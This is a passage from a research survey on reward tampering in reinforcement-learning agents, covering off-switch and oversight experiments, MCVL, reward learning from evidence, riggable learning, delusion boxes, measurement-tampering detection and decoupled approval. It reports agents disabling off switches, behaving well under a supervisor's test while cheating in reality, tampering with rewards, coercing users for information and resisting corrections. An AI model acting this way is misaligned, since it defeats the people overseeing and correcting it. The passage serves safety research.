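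Each agent judges its plans by the current function, as designed, and tampers because that function assigns value to tampering, not in order to be judged by a function that gives more reward. Current-reward-function optimisation therefore removes the incentive to tamper as a means of getting reward, but not the incentive to tamper as an end. An agent that faithfully judged its plans by the tampering-extended objective $U'$ would likewise try to tamper.

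The design's safety then depends on whether the current function is state-based. Everitt and colleagues recommend judging case by case how far their assumptions hold. If people wrote the function by hand, they can check whether the code mentions the settings. If the agent learned the function from rewards, the likelihood argument applies again. Unless someone altered the settings during training, the data cannot be used to confirm that the learned function lacks the bonus.

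Designers could try to enforce the assumption by keeping the settings out of the learned function's inputs. This works if the other inputs contain no information about the settings. But a camera that films the goal area may also film the computer that runs the reward program. If $S_t$ is the state of the entire universe, it includes that computer, so a function that values a change to the computer would count as state-based, and the assumption would no longer rule anything out.

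### Which standard algorithms plan for interference?

Common learning algorithms differ in whether they account for outside interference, so designers may already have chosen between the two ways of planning without realising it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when something overrides an agent's chosen actions. A supervisor might interrupt the agent, or damage might prevent the movement it chose.

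After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's long-run value towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. It bases that state's value on the best action available there, even if a supervisor would prevent the agent from taking it. Q-learning therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action instead of the best one. In *virtual Sarsa*, this is the action that the agent's own policy would pick, and the algorithm ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. In *empirical Sarsa*, it is the action that actually takes place, so the algorithm learns to avoid states where interference will reduce its reward. *Evolution strategies* test whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward, including any that get around the interference.

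Langlois and Everitt proved that the first three algorithms behave like this in the long run if they try every action in every state infinitely often and, for Empirical Sarsa, if a stable solution exists. They also ran all four algorithms in three small environments.

| Algorithm | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Choice under oversight | Reward for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
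| Q-learning | no | yes | real task, cheats everywhere | $-3$ |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes | real task, cheats everywhere | $-3$ |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no | simulated task, cheats | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no | real task, cheats only there | 3 |

In the off-switch environment, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch first. In the whisky environment, drinking earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. Both are interference with the agent's actions, so an algorithm that accounts for one also accounts for the other. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky. Designers can get both right only if they decide which kinds of interference the algorithm treats as part of the world. For the whisky, they could do this by training the algorithm on the actions it intended instead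 of those that took place.

In the oversight environment, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and it can do either honestly or exploit a flaw in the rewards. Before the agent acts on the real task, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation and aborts the run if it cheats there. Doing the real task honestly would earn a reward of 2. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategies found a policy that earns more by behaving well in simulation and cheating in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa always cheated where the supervisor could see it. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may be the most desirable of the four agents, since their failure makes the flaw in the rewards obvious.

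Virtual Sarsa and Q-learning learn the same behaviour, although only Virtual Sarsa is *on-policy*, which means that it learns the value of the policy it is following. This contradicts an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who had suggested that the difference between algorithms depended on whether they were on-policy.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that algorithms like Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, and some versions of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. But besides ignoring interference, the TI-ignoring design scores plans with the current reward function. Q-learning instead learns from the rewards it receives, which is why it settled on the corrupt tile in the corrupt-reward gridworld. An agent can therefore be indifferent to its off switch and still pursue tampered rewards.

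### An implementation from 2026

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces MCVL, a practical method that adds the missing half to Q-learning and similar algorithms. It treats each new experience (the state, action, reward and next state recorded at one step) as a proposed change to the agent. The agent also learns a model that predicts rewards.

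When the reward in a new experience differs noticeably from the predicted reward, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates. It then scores both resulting policies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. If including the experience lowers the score, MCVL discards the experience.

In one test environment, a version of the rocks-and-diamonds board, a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to $+10$. An agent trained on these rewards pushes rocks. Its earlier reward model scores that below bringing diamonds, so MCVL discards the experience. Opryshko and colleagues ran MCVL ten times on each of four gridworlds and three simulated robots. The ordinary algorithms exploited the flawed rewards, while MCVL did about as well on the intended tasks as an agent trained on the intended reward.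 On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm.

The check did not reliably prevent hacking when Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training update. The agent's behaviour changes only after its value estimates have begun to favour the new behaviour, and by then the current function also rates it favourably. Training a copy of the agent for more updates reveals the change while the original estimates are still intact.

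MCVL also needs some initial experience without hacking. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it on boards where hacking was impossible. MCVL behaved like the ordinary algorithm without this data, but avoided hacking in every run when given 300 training steps on one of these boards.

These initial data do not determine how the reward model will score a hack. Nobody flips the switch in them, so they are consistent both with a model that always dislikes rocks and with one that likes rocks once the switch is on. The score depends on how the network generalises, and the experiments give some evidence about this. In one variant, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial stage and trained the agent on its predictions, without any check. The agent matched the one trained on intended rewards in five of the seven tasks, so the models usually generalised well.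 But in a gridworld where a forbidden shortcut normally carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the agent began to hack and its true performance fell sharply. The full method succeeded on this task, but it would not help if the current reward model already valued the hack. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learns to collect boosts instead of following the track.

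MCVL would probably also resist legitimate corrections, much as a TI-considering agent does. If the initial data rewarded rocks by mistake, training on the corrected rewards would produce a policy that brings diamonds. The current model would give this policy a low score, so MCVL would discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting model "can entrench bad preferences".

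For most tasks, MCVL also scored policies in the true environment instead of in a learned model of it. This mattered in a gridworld where the agent waters tomatoes and a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, because MCVL avoided the bucket only when it had a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. Hibbard proposed dealing with such input tampering by computing utility from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly from its observations.

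## Can rewards be evidence of the goal instead of the goal itself?

An agent could treat its rewards as evidence about what its users want, much as a driver treats a fuel gauge as evidence of how much fuel is in the tank. The driver wants fuel, so jamming the needle at "full" would only leave the driver less well informed. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an agent that learns its goal from evidence. They argue that such an agent can plan for corrections without resisting them, whereas their two current-reward-function designs either resist corrections or plan as if none will come.

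### Direct learning

An agent that uses *direct learning* has no implemented reward function, at least in concept. It maximises the expected sum of intended rewards,

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_*) \,\Big|\, D\right],$$

where $D$ is everything its users have told it through ratings, corrections, demonstrations or instructions. The agent doesn't know $\Theta_*$, so it starts with a prior over possible goals and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its actions can't change $\Theta_*$, because that is a fact about what the designers want. They can change the data, but the data affect the intended reward only through what the agent does next. As with the step count in the fitness app, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative.

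Suppose an agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board considers two goals equally likely. One gives $+1$ for each rock and $-1$ for each diamond in the goal area, and the other gives the reverse. The agent can ask the user, whose answer is right nine times in ten. If the user says "rocks", bringing both rocks has an expected value of $0.9\times 2 - 0.1\times 2 = 1.6$ per step. If the user says "diamonds", bringing the diamond has an expected value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The agent expects each answer half the time, so asking is worth 1.2 per step, while no plan without asking is worth more than 0.

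Now suppose the agent could force the user to say "rocks" whatever the user wants. It would hear the same answer under both goals and learn nothing. Its best plan would still be worth 0, so forcing the answer, unlike asking, gains it nothing.

On the original board, the user's correction provides the evidence. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if a direct learner knows the correction is trustworthy, it will visit the user as soon as possible and then bring the diamond. If the board also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not change its beliefs in response to that source.

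These results rely on assumptions analogous to the three behind current-reward-function optimisation. One is that the intended reward does not depend on the data themselves. An agent that thought its users might value high ratings for their own sake would have a reason to produce high ratings by any means.

### Counterfactual learning

With *counterfactual learning*, the agent optimises the reward function that its users would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a reward function in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it is told to maximise the one that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that function itself. If it is told to maximise the one that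 would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write something, but what it writes is no evidence of what would have been there.

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the settings can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It therefore brings the diamond, whether or not it visits the user.

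The agent can learn from experience how users respond to it, so designers don't have to write a rule for what each response reveals about the goal. However, its predictions are reliable only if users respond by the same process in the imagined case as in the actual one. The agent may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. For instance, if a robot knocks over a vase and its owner forbids this, the robot might ignore the correction because the owner would never have mentioned vases if it had stood still.

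### How an agent can steer what it learns

Everitt and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* when the agent's actions can't change the expected result of the learning. Armstrong and colleagues call that property *unriggable* and use *uninfluenceable* for a stricter property. They consider a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can earn reward more easily as a banker.

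A learning process $\rho$ assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history $h$. It is uninfluenceable if there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns these probabilities from the environment $\mu$ alone, so that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The history then matters only because it helps the agent work out which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

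$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h,\rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and remains so from any later point in the history. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the child's case shows that the reverse can fail.

| What the child believes | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable |
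| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

When the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But in an environment where they disagree, its goal depends on which parent it asks, so the environment alone doesn't determine the goal.

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose a banker's goal is worth 10, a doctor's goal is worth 1, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal.

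| | Value by the banker's goal | Value by the doctor's goal | Goal the child adopts | Value by that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse under both goals, but a child that maximises the reward it will end up with asks her and gets a reward of 9.

The main theorem of Armstrong and colleagues generalises this example. A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is sure to do better according to every reward function that the agent might learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses such a policy. If the process is riggable, its candidate reward functions can be swapped for others, while preserving weighted averages between them, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. The theorem therefore shows that any riggable process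 would lead an agent to harm itself under some set of candidate rewards, but not necessarily under the ones it actually has.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

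Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so an agent with an uninfluenceable process could also lose on purpose. Uninfluenceable learning makes the goal depend on facts outside the agent's control, but designers still have to choose the right facts.

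They tested the career example in a small gridworld using Q-learning. The agent can walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and each move reduces its reward by 0.1. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. The mother's answer is correct by definition. A standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and if it hears none, its goal is an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. A counterfactual agent adopts the answer it would have heard if it had walked to the mother.

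| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own goal | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | $-0.1$ | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

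In the first case, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but it must hear her say it before the money is worth the full 10. In the second case, it knows that both parents will say "doctor" and avoids asking, because hearing the answer would make the money worthless to it.

The counterfactual agent does better partly because its safe policy leads to the right parent. If that policy led to the father, his answer would define the agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, designers must settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

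### A rule that the data cannot check

A direct learner needs a rule for what data to expect under each goal, $P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)$. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the agent ignored forced answers because, under its rule, force would produce "rocks" whichever goal was correct. Suppose the designers never considered force and wrote a rule that treats every answer as 90% likely to be right. If the agent uses its separate experience of people to predict their answers, it knows that force always produces "rocks". It therefore expects forcing the answer to leave it 90% confident that the user wants rocks, with a plan worth 1.6 per step. Asking honestly is still worth only 1.2, so the agent now gains by forcing the answer.

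More data won't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the agent can observe what people say under pressure but never observes $\Theta_*$ or the intended reward. Suppose it forces the user to answer a hundred times and hears "rocks" each time. Either forced answers carry no information, or the user wants rocks and force makes people answer truthfully. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is 1, so the agent has to rely on its prior, as the Bayesian agent in Theorem 16 did.

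Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that the designers must write this rule themselves. One proposal is to derive it from the assumption that users are roughly rational, meaning that they choose an action more often the better it serves the intended goal. But this assumption is least reliable after tampering, because a user whom the agent has deceived or coerced may act in ways that do not serve their original goal at all.

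### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Perhaps an agent could learn from enough observation both what people want and how their wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of behaviour isn't enough. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and so represents all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ must find a pair for which

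$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Every reward function is compatible with the policy $\pi$ under some planner, because a planner could produce $\pi$ whatever the reward. For example, someone who often eats chocolate may like it and be good at getting what they like, or they may hate it and be so irrational that they always do the opposite of what they want.

If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ reverses the sign of any reward function before planning. We would normally reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated, but it takes only a few extra bits to describe, so a simplicity prior hardly favours either explanation.

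Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. Another is that the person values each action they take for its own sake. Both are only slightly longer than $\pi$, and no explanation can be much shorter than $\pi$, because it has to generate $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human wants and biases would be considerably longer, because it must specify many particular biases and because people disagree about what is rational, even within one culture.

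The same ambiguity arises when an agent manipulates a person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an agent that can override a person's behaviour, with drugs or brain surgery for example, so that the person perfectly pursues a new goal. An observer could conclude that the person's goal hasn't changed and the agent has forced them to act against it. But the behaviour also fits a "twisted" reward function, which matches the original goal when the agent leaves the person alone and the new goal after the override. This twisted function resembles a tampering-extended objective.

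A low probability for the twisted function may not protect the person. Suppose that without interference the person's life is worth 0.5 per step by either function. After the override it is worth 0.497 by the original goal and 1 by the twisted one, because the agent has chosen a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. If the agent gives the twisted function a probability of only 1%, overriding is worth

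$$0.99 \times 0.497 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.502,$$

which is slightly more than 0.5. The agent therefore overrides the person even though it is 99% sure that this makes their life worse.

Yet people infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs they could not get from behaviour alone about which goals and biases are likely. Designers could try to build such assumptions into an agent.

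They could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Suppose Alice, holding a strong hand at poker, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds better cards. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, but inspecting it would show which goal she has only if they knew what each step represented.

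### The incentive to get more information

An agent that never gains by distorting evidence may still go to great lengths to get it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences.

In the rocks-and-diamonds example, an honest answer that is right nine times in ten makes the agent's plans worth 1.2 per step. A fully reliable answer would make them worth $\tfrac12\times 2 + \tfrac12\times 1 = 1.5$, so over 1,000 steps the agent would sacrifice up to 300 units of intended reward to get one. If interrogating the user could make the answer fully reliable, the agent would have a reason to do it, because neither of its candidate goals gives any weight to how the user feels. Unriggable learning does not remove this reason, because interrogation does not shift the average goal. The agent still expects each goal to be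 the true one half the time. Designers could include a penalty for coercion in every candidate goal, but the agent would then weigh that penalty against the value of the information.

The opposite problem arises once an agent thinks it knows enough. A direct learner will ignore a correction that it considers uninformative, which is harmful if its rule for interpreting corrections is wrong. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process, so that it won't resist them. If the learning goes wrong, users can replace the learning process with one that outputs whatever reward function they have installed.

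### The delusion box

So far, the intended reward has been a function of the true state of the world, but real agents receive only observations. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. Hibbard recounts that they considered four kinds of agent and argued that three would use the box.

A reinforcement learner would use the box to observe the maximum reward. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would make itself observe that it had reached the goal, and an agent that wants to predict its observations would make them easy to predict. But an agent that seeks knowledge does not consistently choose the box. It prefers histories it considered improbable, and observations it designed itself are unlikely to surprise it.

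For the reinforcement learner, let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and suppose it can earn 0.8 per step without the box, where the maximum is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Ring and Orseau allow that if there is no box, doing without it might be worth as much as 1, so not using it is worth at most $0.8P + (1-P)$. The agent uses the box once

$$P > 0.8P + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is, once } P > \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

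An agent that explores and finds the box will pass this threshold. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

### Rewards based on histories

A reward function based on the full history of actions and observations, rather than just the latest image, may be able to detect that the agent visited the tile that adds fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, such a reward function can avoid input tampering by giving reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. On their board with fake diamonds, it would reward an agent only for stepping up, then right, and then stopping.

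Designers who could write this function would already know what the agent should do and could program it directly. A useful reward function must recognise success however the agent achieves it, so it must also recognise tampering by methods the designers haven't thought of. A history-based function also can't deter an agent from replacing it, because a function no longer in use can't penalise anything, so designers must combine it with one of the remedies for reward-function tampering.

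### Rewards based on beliefs

Hibbard starts by observing that people often judge how things are going by what they believe, not by what they currently see. For example, he cares about his dogs and believes they are resting happily in the kitchen, although he can't see them. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

His agent first learns a model $q$ of the world from its history $h$. It then calculates utility from what the model implies about the hidden state of the world:

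$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible histories of that hidden state. Suppose an agent has covered its view with four fake diamonds, and its model gives a probability of 95% that the goal area contains no real diamond and 5% that it contains one. A reward function that counts visible diamonds gives 4, while one that uses the agent's beliefs gives 0.05. Adding fake diamonds therefore no longer benefits the agent. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

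The reward function must refer to the part of the learned model that represents diamonds. Designers haven't seen that model when they design the agent, so Hibbard proposes that they write specifications for the agent to match against it later. For example, a specification might identify a person by name, address, physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent has no goal and must keep searching.

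Matching the agent's beliefs to the wrong states could be worse than not matching them at all. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a model stores its beliefs as two numbers. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another might represent the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second, and further training could cause such a switch without any tampering. Even if the model stays the same and the delusion box is useless to the agent, the agent can get unearned reward by entering a belief state that the reward function wrongly rewards.

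The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. A model that learns only to predict observations need not track a real diamond behind a picture unless the diamond could affect what the agent sees later. On the board with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake, so the real positions matter for prediction. If the pictures were permanent and nothing else revealed the diamonds, the model could stop tracking them without making its predictions worse.

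Designers might train a reward function to read the agent's beliefs by giving it examples where the designers know the truth. If these examples contain no tampering, "there is a diamond in the goal area" and "the camera will show a diamond in the goal area" fit them equally well. The ambiguity between the distal and proximal models then recurs, because the reward function could learn to read either belief.

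### Detecting tampered measurements with language models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model's internal representations can separate these two readings. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs. Each begins with a diamond in a vault, and a "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the contents. The three measurements are the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and a printed list of its contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and print a diamond in its list. All three measurements then indicate a diamond that isn't there, which the paper calls a *fake positive*.

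They first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. For simple, *trusted* programs, the measurements were always right. For a wider *untrusted* set, the detector's training data included the measurements but not the truth. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

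The trusted examples fit both readings, so one technique uses failed tampering in the untrusted set. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise these inconsistent cases, then used it to look for similar activity in cases where all the measurements were positive.

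| Dataset | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | code imitates a missing diamond | four techniques, including this probe, clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | the AI plans to deceive the auditors | the probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text edited under a list of conditions | other edits imitate the one being measured | the probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the truth |
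| Correctness of short programs | a wrong program passes every test | no technique beat the baselines |

On the stories, some simpler methods did worse than guessing, because they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. The failure on program correctness is harder to interpret. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, and passes because each test adds a number to itself. Nobody has interfered with the tests, so this is closer to gaming than to tampering. The probe was also designed to find failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, and Roger and colleagues point out that neither this dataset nor the edited texts contain any.

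Even the good results may somewhat overstate how well the techniques would work in practice. Roger and colleagues used the true labels, which designers facing real tampering would not have, to decide which techniques to feature. The models were also small by current standards, at 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Most importantly, the examples were fixed, and no agent was trying to evade detection. Redwood Research's accompanying post, *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, suggests that if developers could reliably extract a model's knowledge of tampering, they could train it not to tamper. But such training would reward any tampering the detector missed, so good results on fixed examples don't establish that a detector would stay reliable during training.

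A later Redwood Research post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, relates the problem to training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. According to the post, tampering detection is more likely to succeed than weak-to-strong generalization in general. This may be because tampering can leave traces, such as measurements that disagree.

Another approach looks for unusual internal activity without first specifying what tampering looks like. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. Its detector records the models' internal activity on Alice's easy questions, where people can check the answers, and measures how far the activity on harder questions departs from it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose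 (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many versions of this method. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the method may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but is not yet good enough where the stakes are high.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) consider the case where a misleading feature matches the intended one on every labelled example, and propose learning a set of concepts instead of one. For the vault, the set might include both "the diamond is there" and "the measurements indicate that it is there". Designers could then look for cases where the two disagree, although they would still need to recognise the truth in at least some of them.

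## Do separate feedback, short horizons and limited optimisation prevent tampering?

An agent that treats rewards as evidence can still go wrong if all its evidence about a state comes from that state, because it has nothing to check a false reading against. One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. Other designs limit how far ahead the agent plans or how hard it searches for the highest reward. Some of these designs remove the gain from tampering, while others only make tampering less likely.

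### Learning about a state from elsewhere

The house robot in the corrupt-reward model can learn the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its reward sensor short-circuits. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can get information about the reward of another state. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

In the paper that introduced the corrupt-reward model, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, meaning the reports it receives there may be false.

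| | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | Possible intended rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | state 1 gives 0 | state 2 gives 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | state 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | state 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the case where both readings are false. Decoupled feedback gives it the same two reports in both states. If either report were false, both states would be corrupt, which is already ruled out, so both reports are true.

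Two sources are enough here because they agree. If one reported 0 and the other 1 for the same state, one would be wrong, but the agent could not determine which. A third source would show which one, because at most one of the three is wrong and the other two agree.

The general theorem allows up to $q$ corrupt states. An agent that can reach every state can learn all the intended rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. Of $2q+1$ reports, at most $q$ are false, so at least $q+1$ are true and match. Under these conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent from Theorem 16 falls to zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, the proof's bound on the expected learning time is about $8\times10^{16}$ steps, although that bound is for an agent that moves at random.

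Everitt and colleagues consider several sources of decoupled feedback. Stories and supervisor ratings could both realistically meet the theorem's condition. Stories can describe almost any state, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. A supervisor can rate any situation while the agent is safely back in the lab. Watching a person act is less reliable, because actions mainly reveal how the person compares nearby states. In one example, the agent gets evidence of a person's preference only in a state where it misperceives what the person does. The agent settles in the wrong state and has the highest possible regret.

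Limiting the number of corrupt states makes sense for a sensor that fails in certain places, but less so for tampering with lasting effects. If the robot rewrites the program that stores its reports, or persuades its owner that standing in showers is useful, every state it can reach afterwards may be corrupt, and a majority of later reports would then not help. A majority also would not correct a supervisor's fixed misjudgement, because the agent will hear it wherever it asks. Everitt and colleagues leave corruption that the agent can influence as an open problem.

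### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to actions. A supervisor rates each action's overall desirability, including its long-term consequences, and this rating is called *approval*. Because approval already takes the future into account, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval, without adding up later rewards.

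If the supervisor rated every action before the agent took it, no action could corrupt its own rating, but the agent would have to wait for an answer at every step. *Decoupled approval* achieves a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the training algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an action $a$ from the agent's policy $\pi_\theta$, and the agent carries it out.
2. It separately draws a second action $k$, the *query*, from the same policy.
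3. The supervisor rates $k$, and the agent receives a rating $\tilde d$, which action $a$ may have corrupted.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ according to the rating of $k$, with a step size of $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

The main assumption is that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's true approval of $k$ in state $s$, the agent receives $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. The offset $c_{s'}$ depends on the state $s'$ that the agent's action leads to, but not on the query $k$.

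Suppose working deserves an approval rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The agent currently works half the time and tampers half the time.

| | Average rating of working | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Supervisor rates a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

When the supervisor rates a separately drawn action, tampering inflates half of all ratings, but it inflates ratings of working as often as ratings of tampering, so working keeps its lead of 1. A single update can still go wrong, such as when the agent tampers and the query is also about tampering, but these errors cancel on average. The general proof relies on the same cancellation. Since $a$ and $k$ are independent, the offset contributes $\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]$ to the average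 update, and the second factor is always zero.

Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version of Q-learning converges to the policy with the highest true approval, provided it corrects for updating its estimates for some actions more often than for others. Without this correction, it can converge to tampering even with the same feedback. This failure comes from the learning algorithm, so an analysis of the agent's objective alone would miss it.

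They consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings. It fails for *self-aggrandising* actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. An assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded was good for them, for example. Suppose that, in the earlier example, tampering adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average rating of tampering is $10p$, against 1 for working. Training then discourages tampering when $p$ is below 10% and encourages it when $p$ is above 10%. This agrees with their suggestion that the method may still work if the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandising actions, but the method doesn't protect against an agent that already tampers often.

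### The REALab experiments

In REALab, a simulator by Kumar and colleagues, feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. A *register* is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them encodes a number. The agent corrupts the next reading if it pushes one block, and all later readings if it pushes the other.

Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to get a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

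| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
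| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy directly, as in the four steps above. The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is probably accidental. The decoupled policy gradient had the same rate.

Most of the drop from 78% occurred without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered when they came across a register, but they didn't go looking for one because they didn't plan for later ratings. Decoupling reduced tampering by another 12 to 14 percentage points. Each result is an average of two training runs. The tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates differed by 20.

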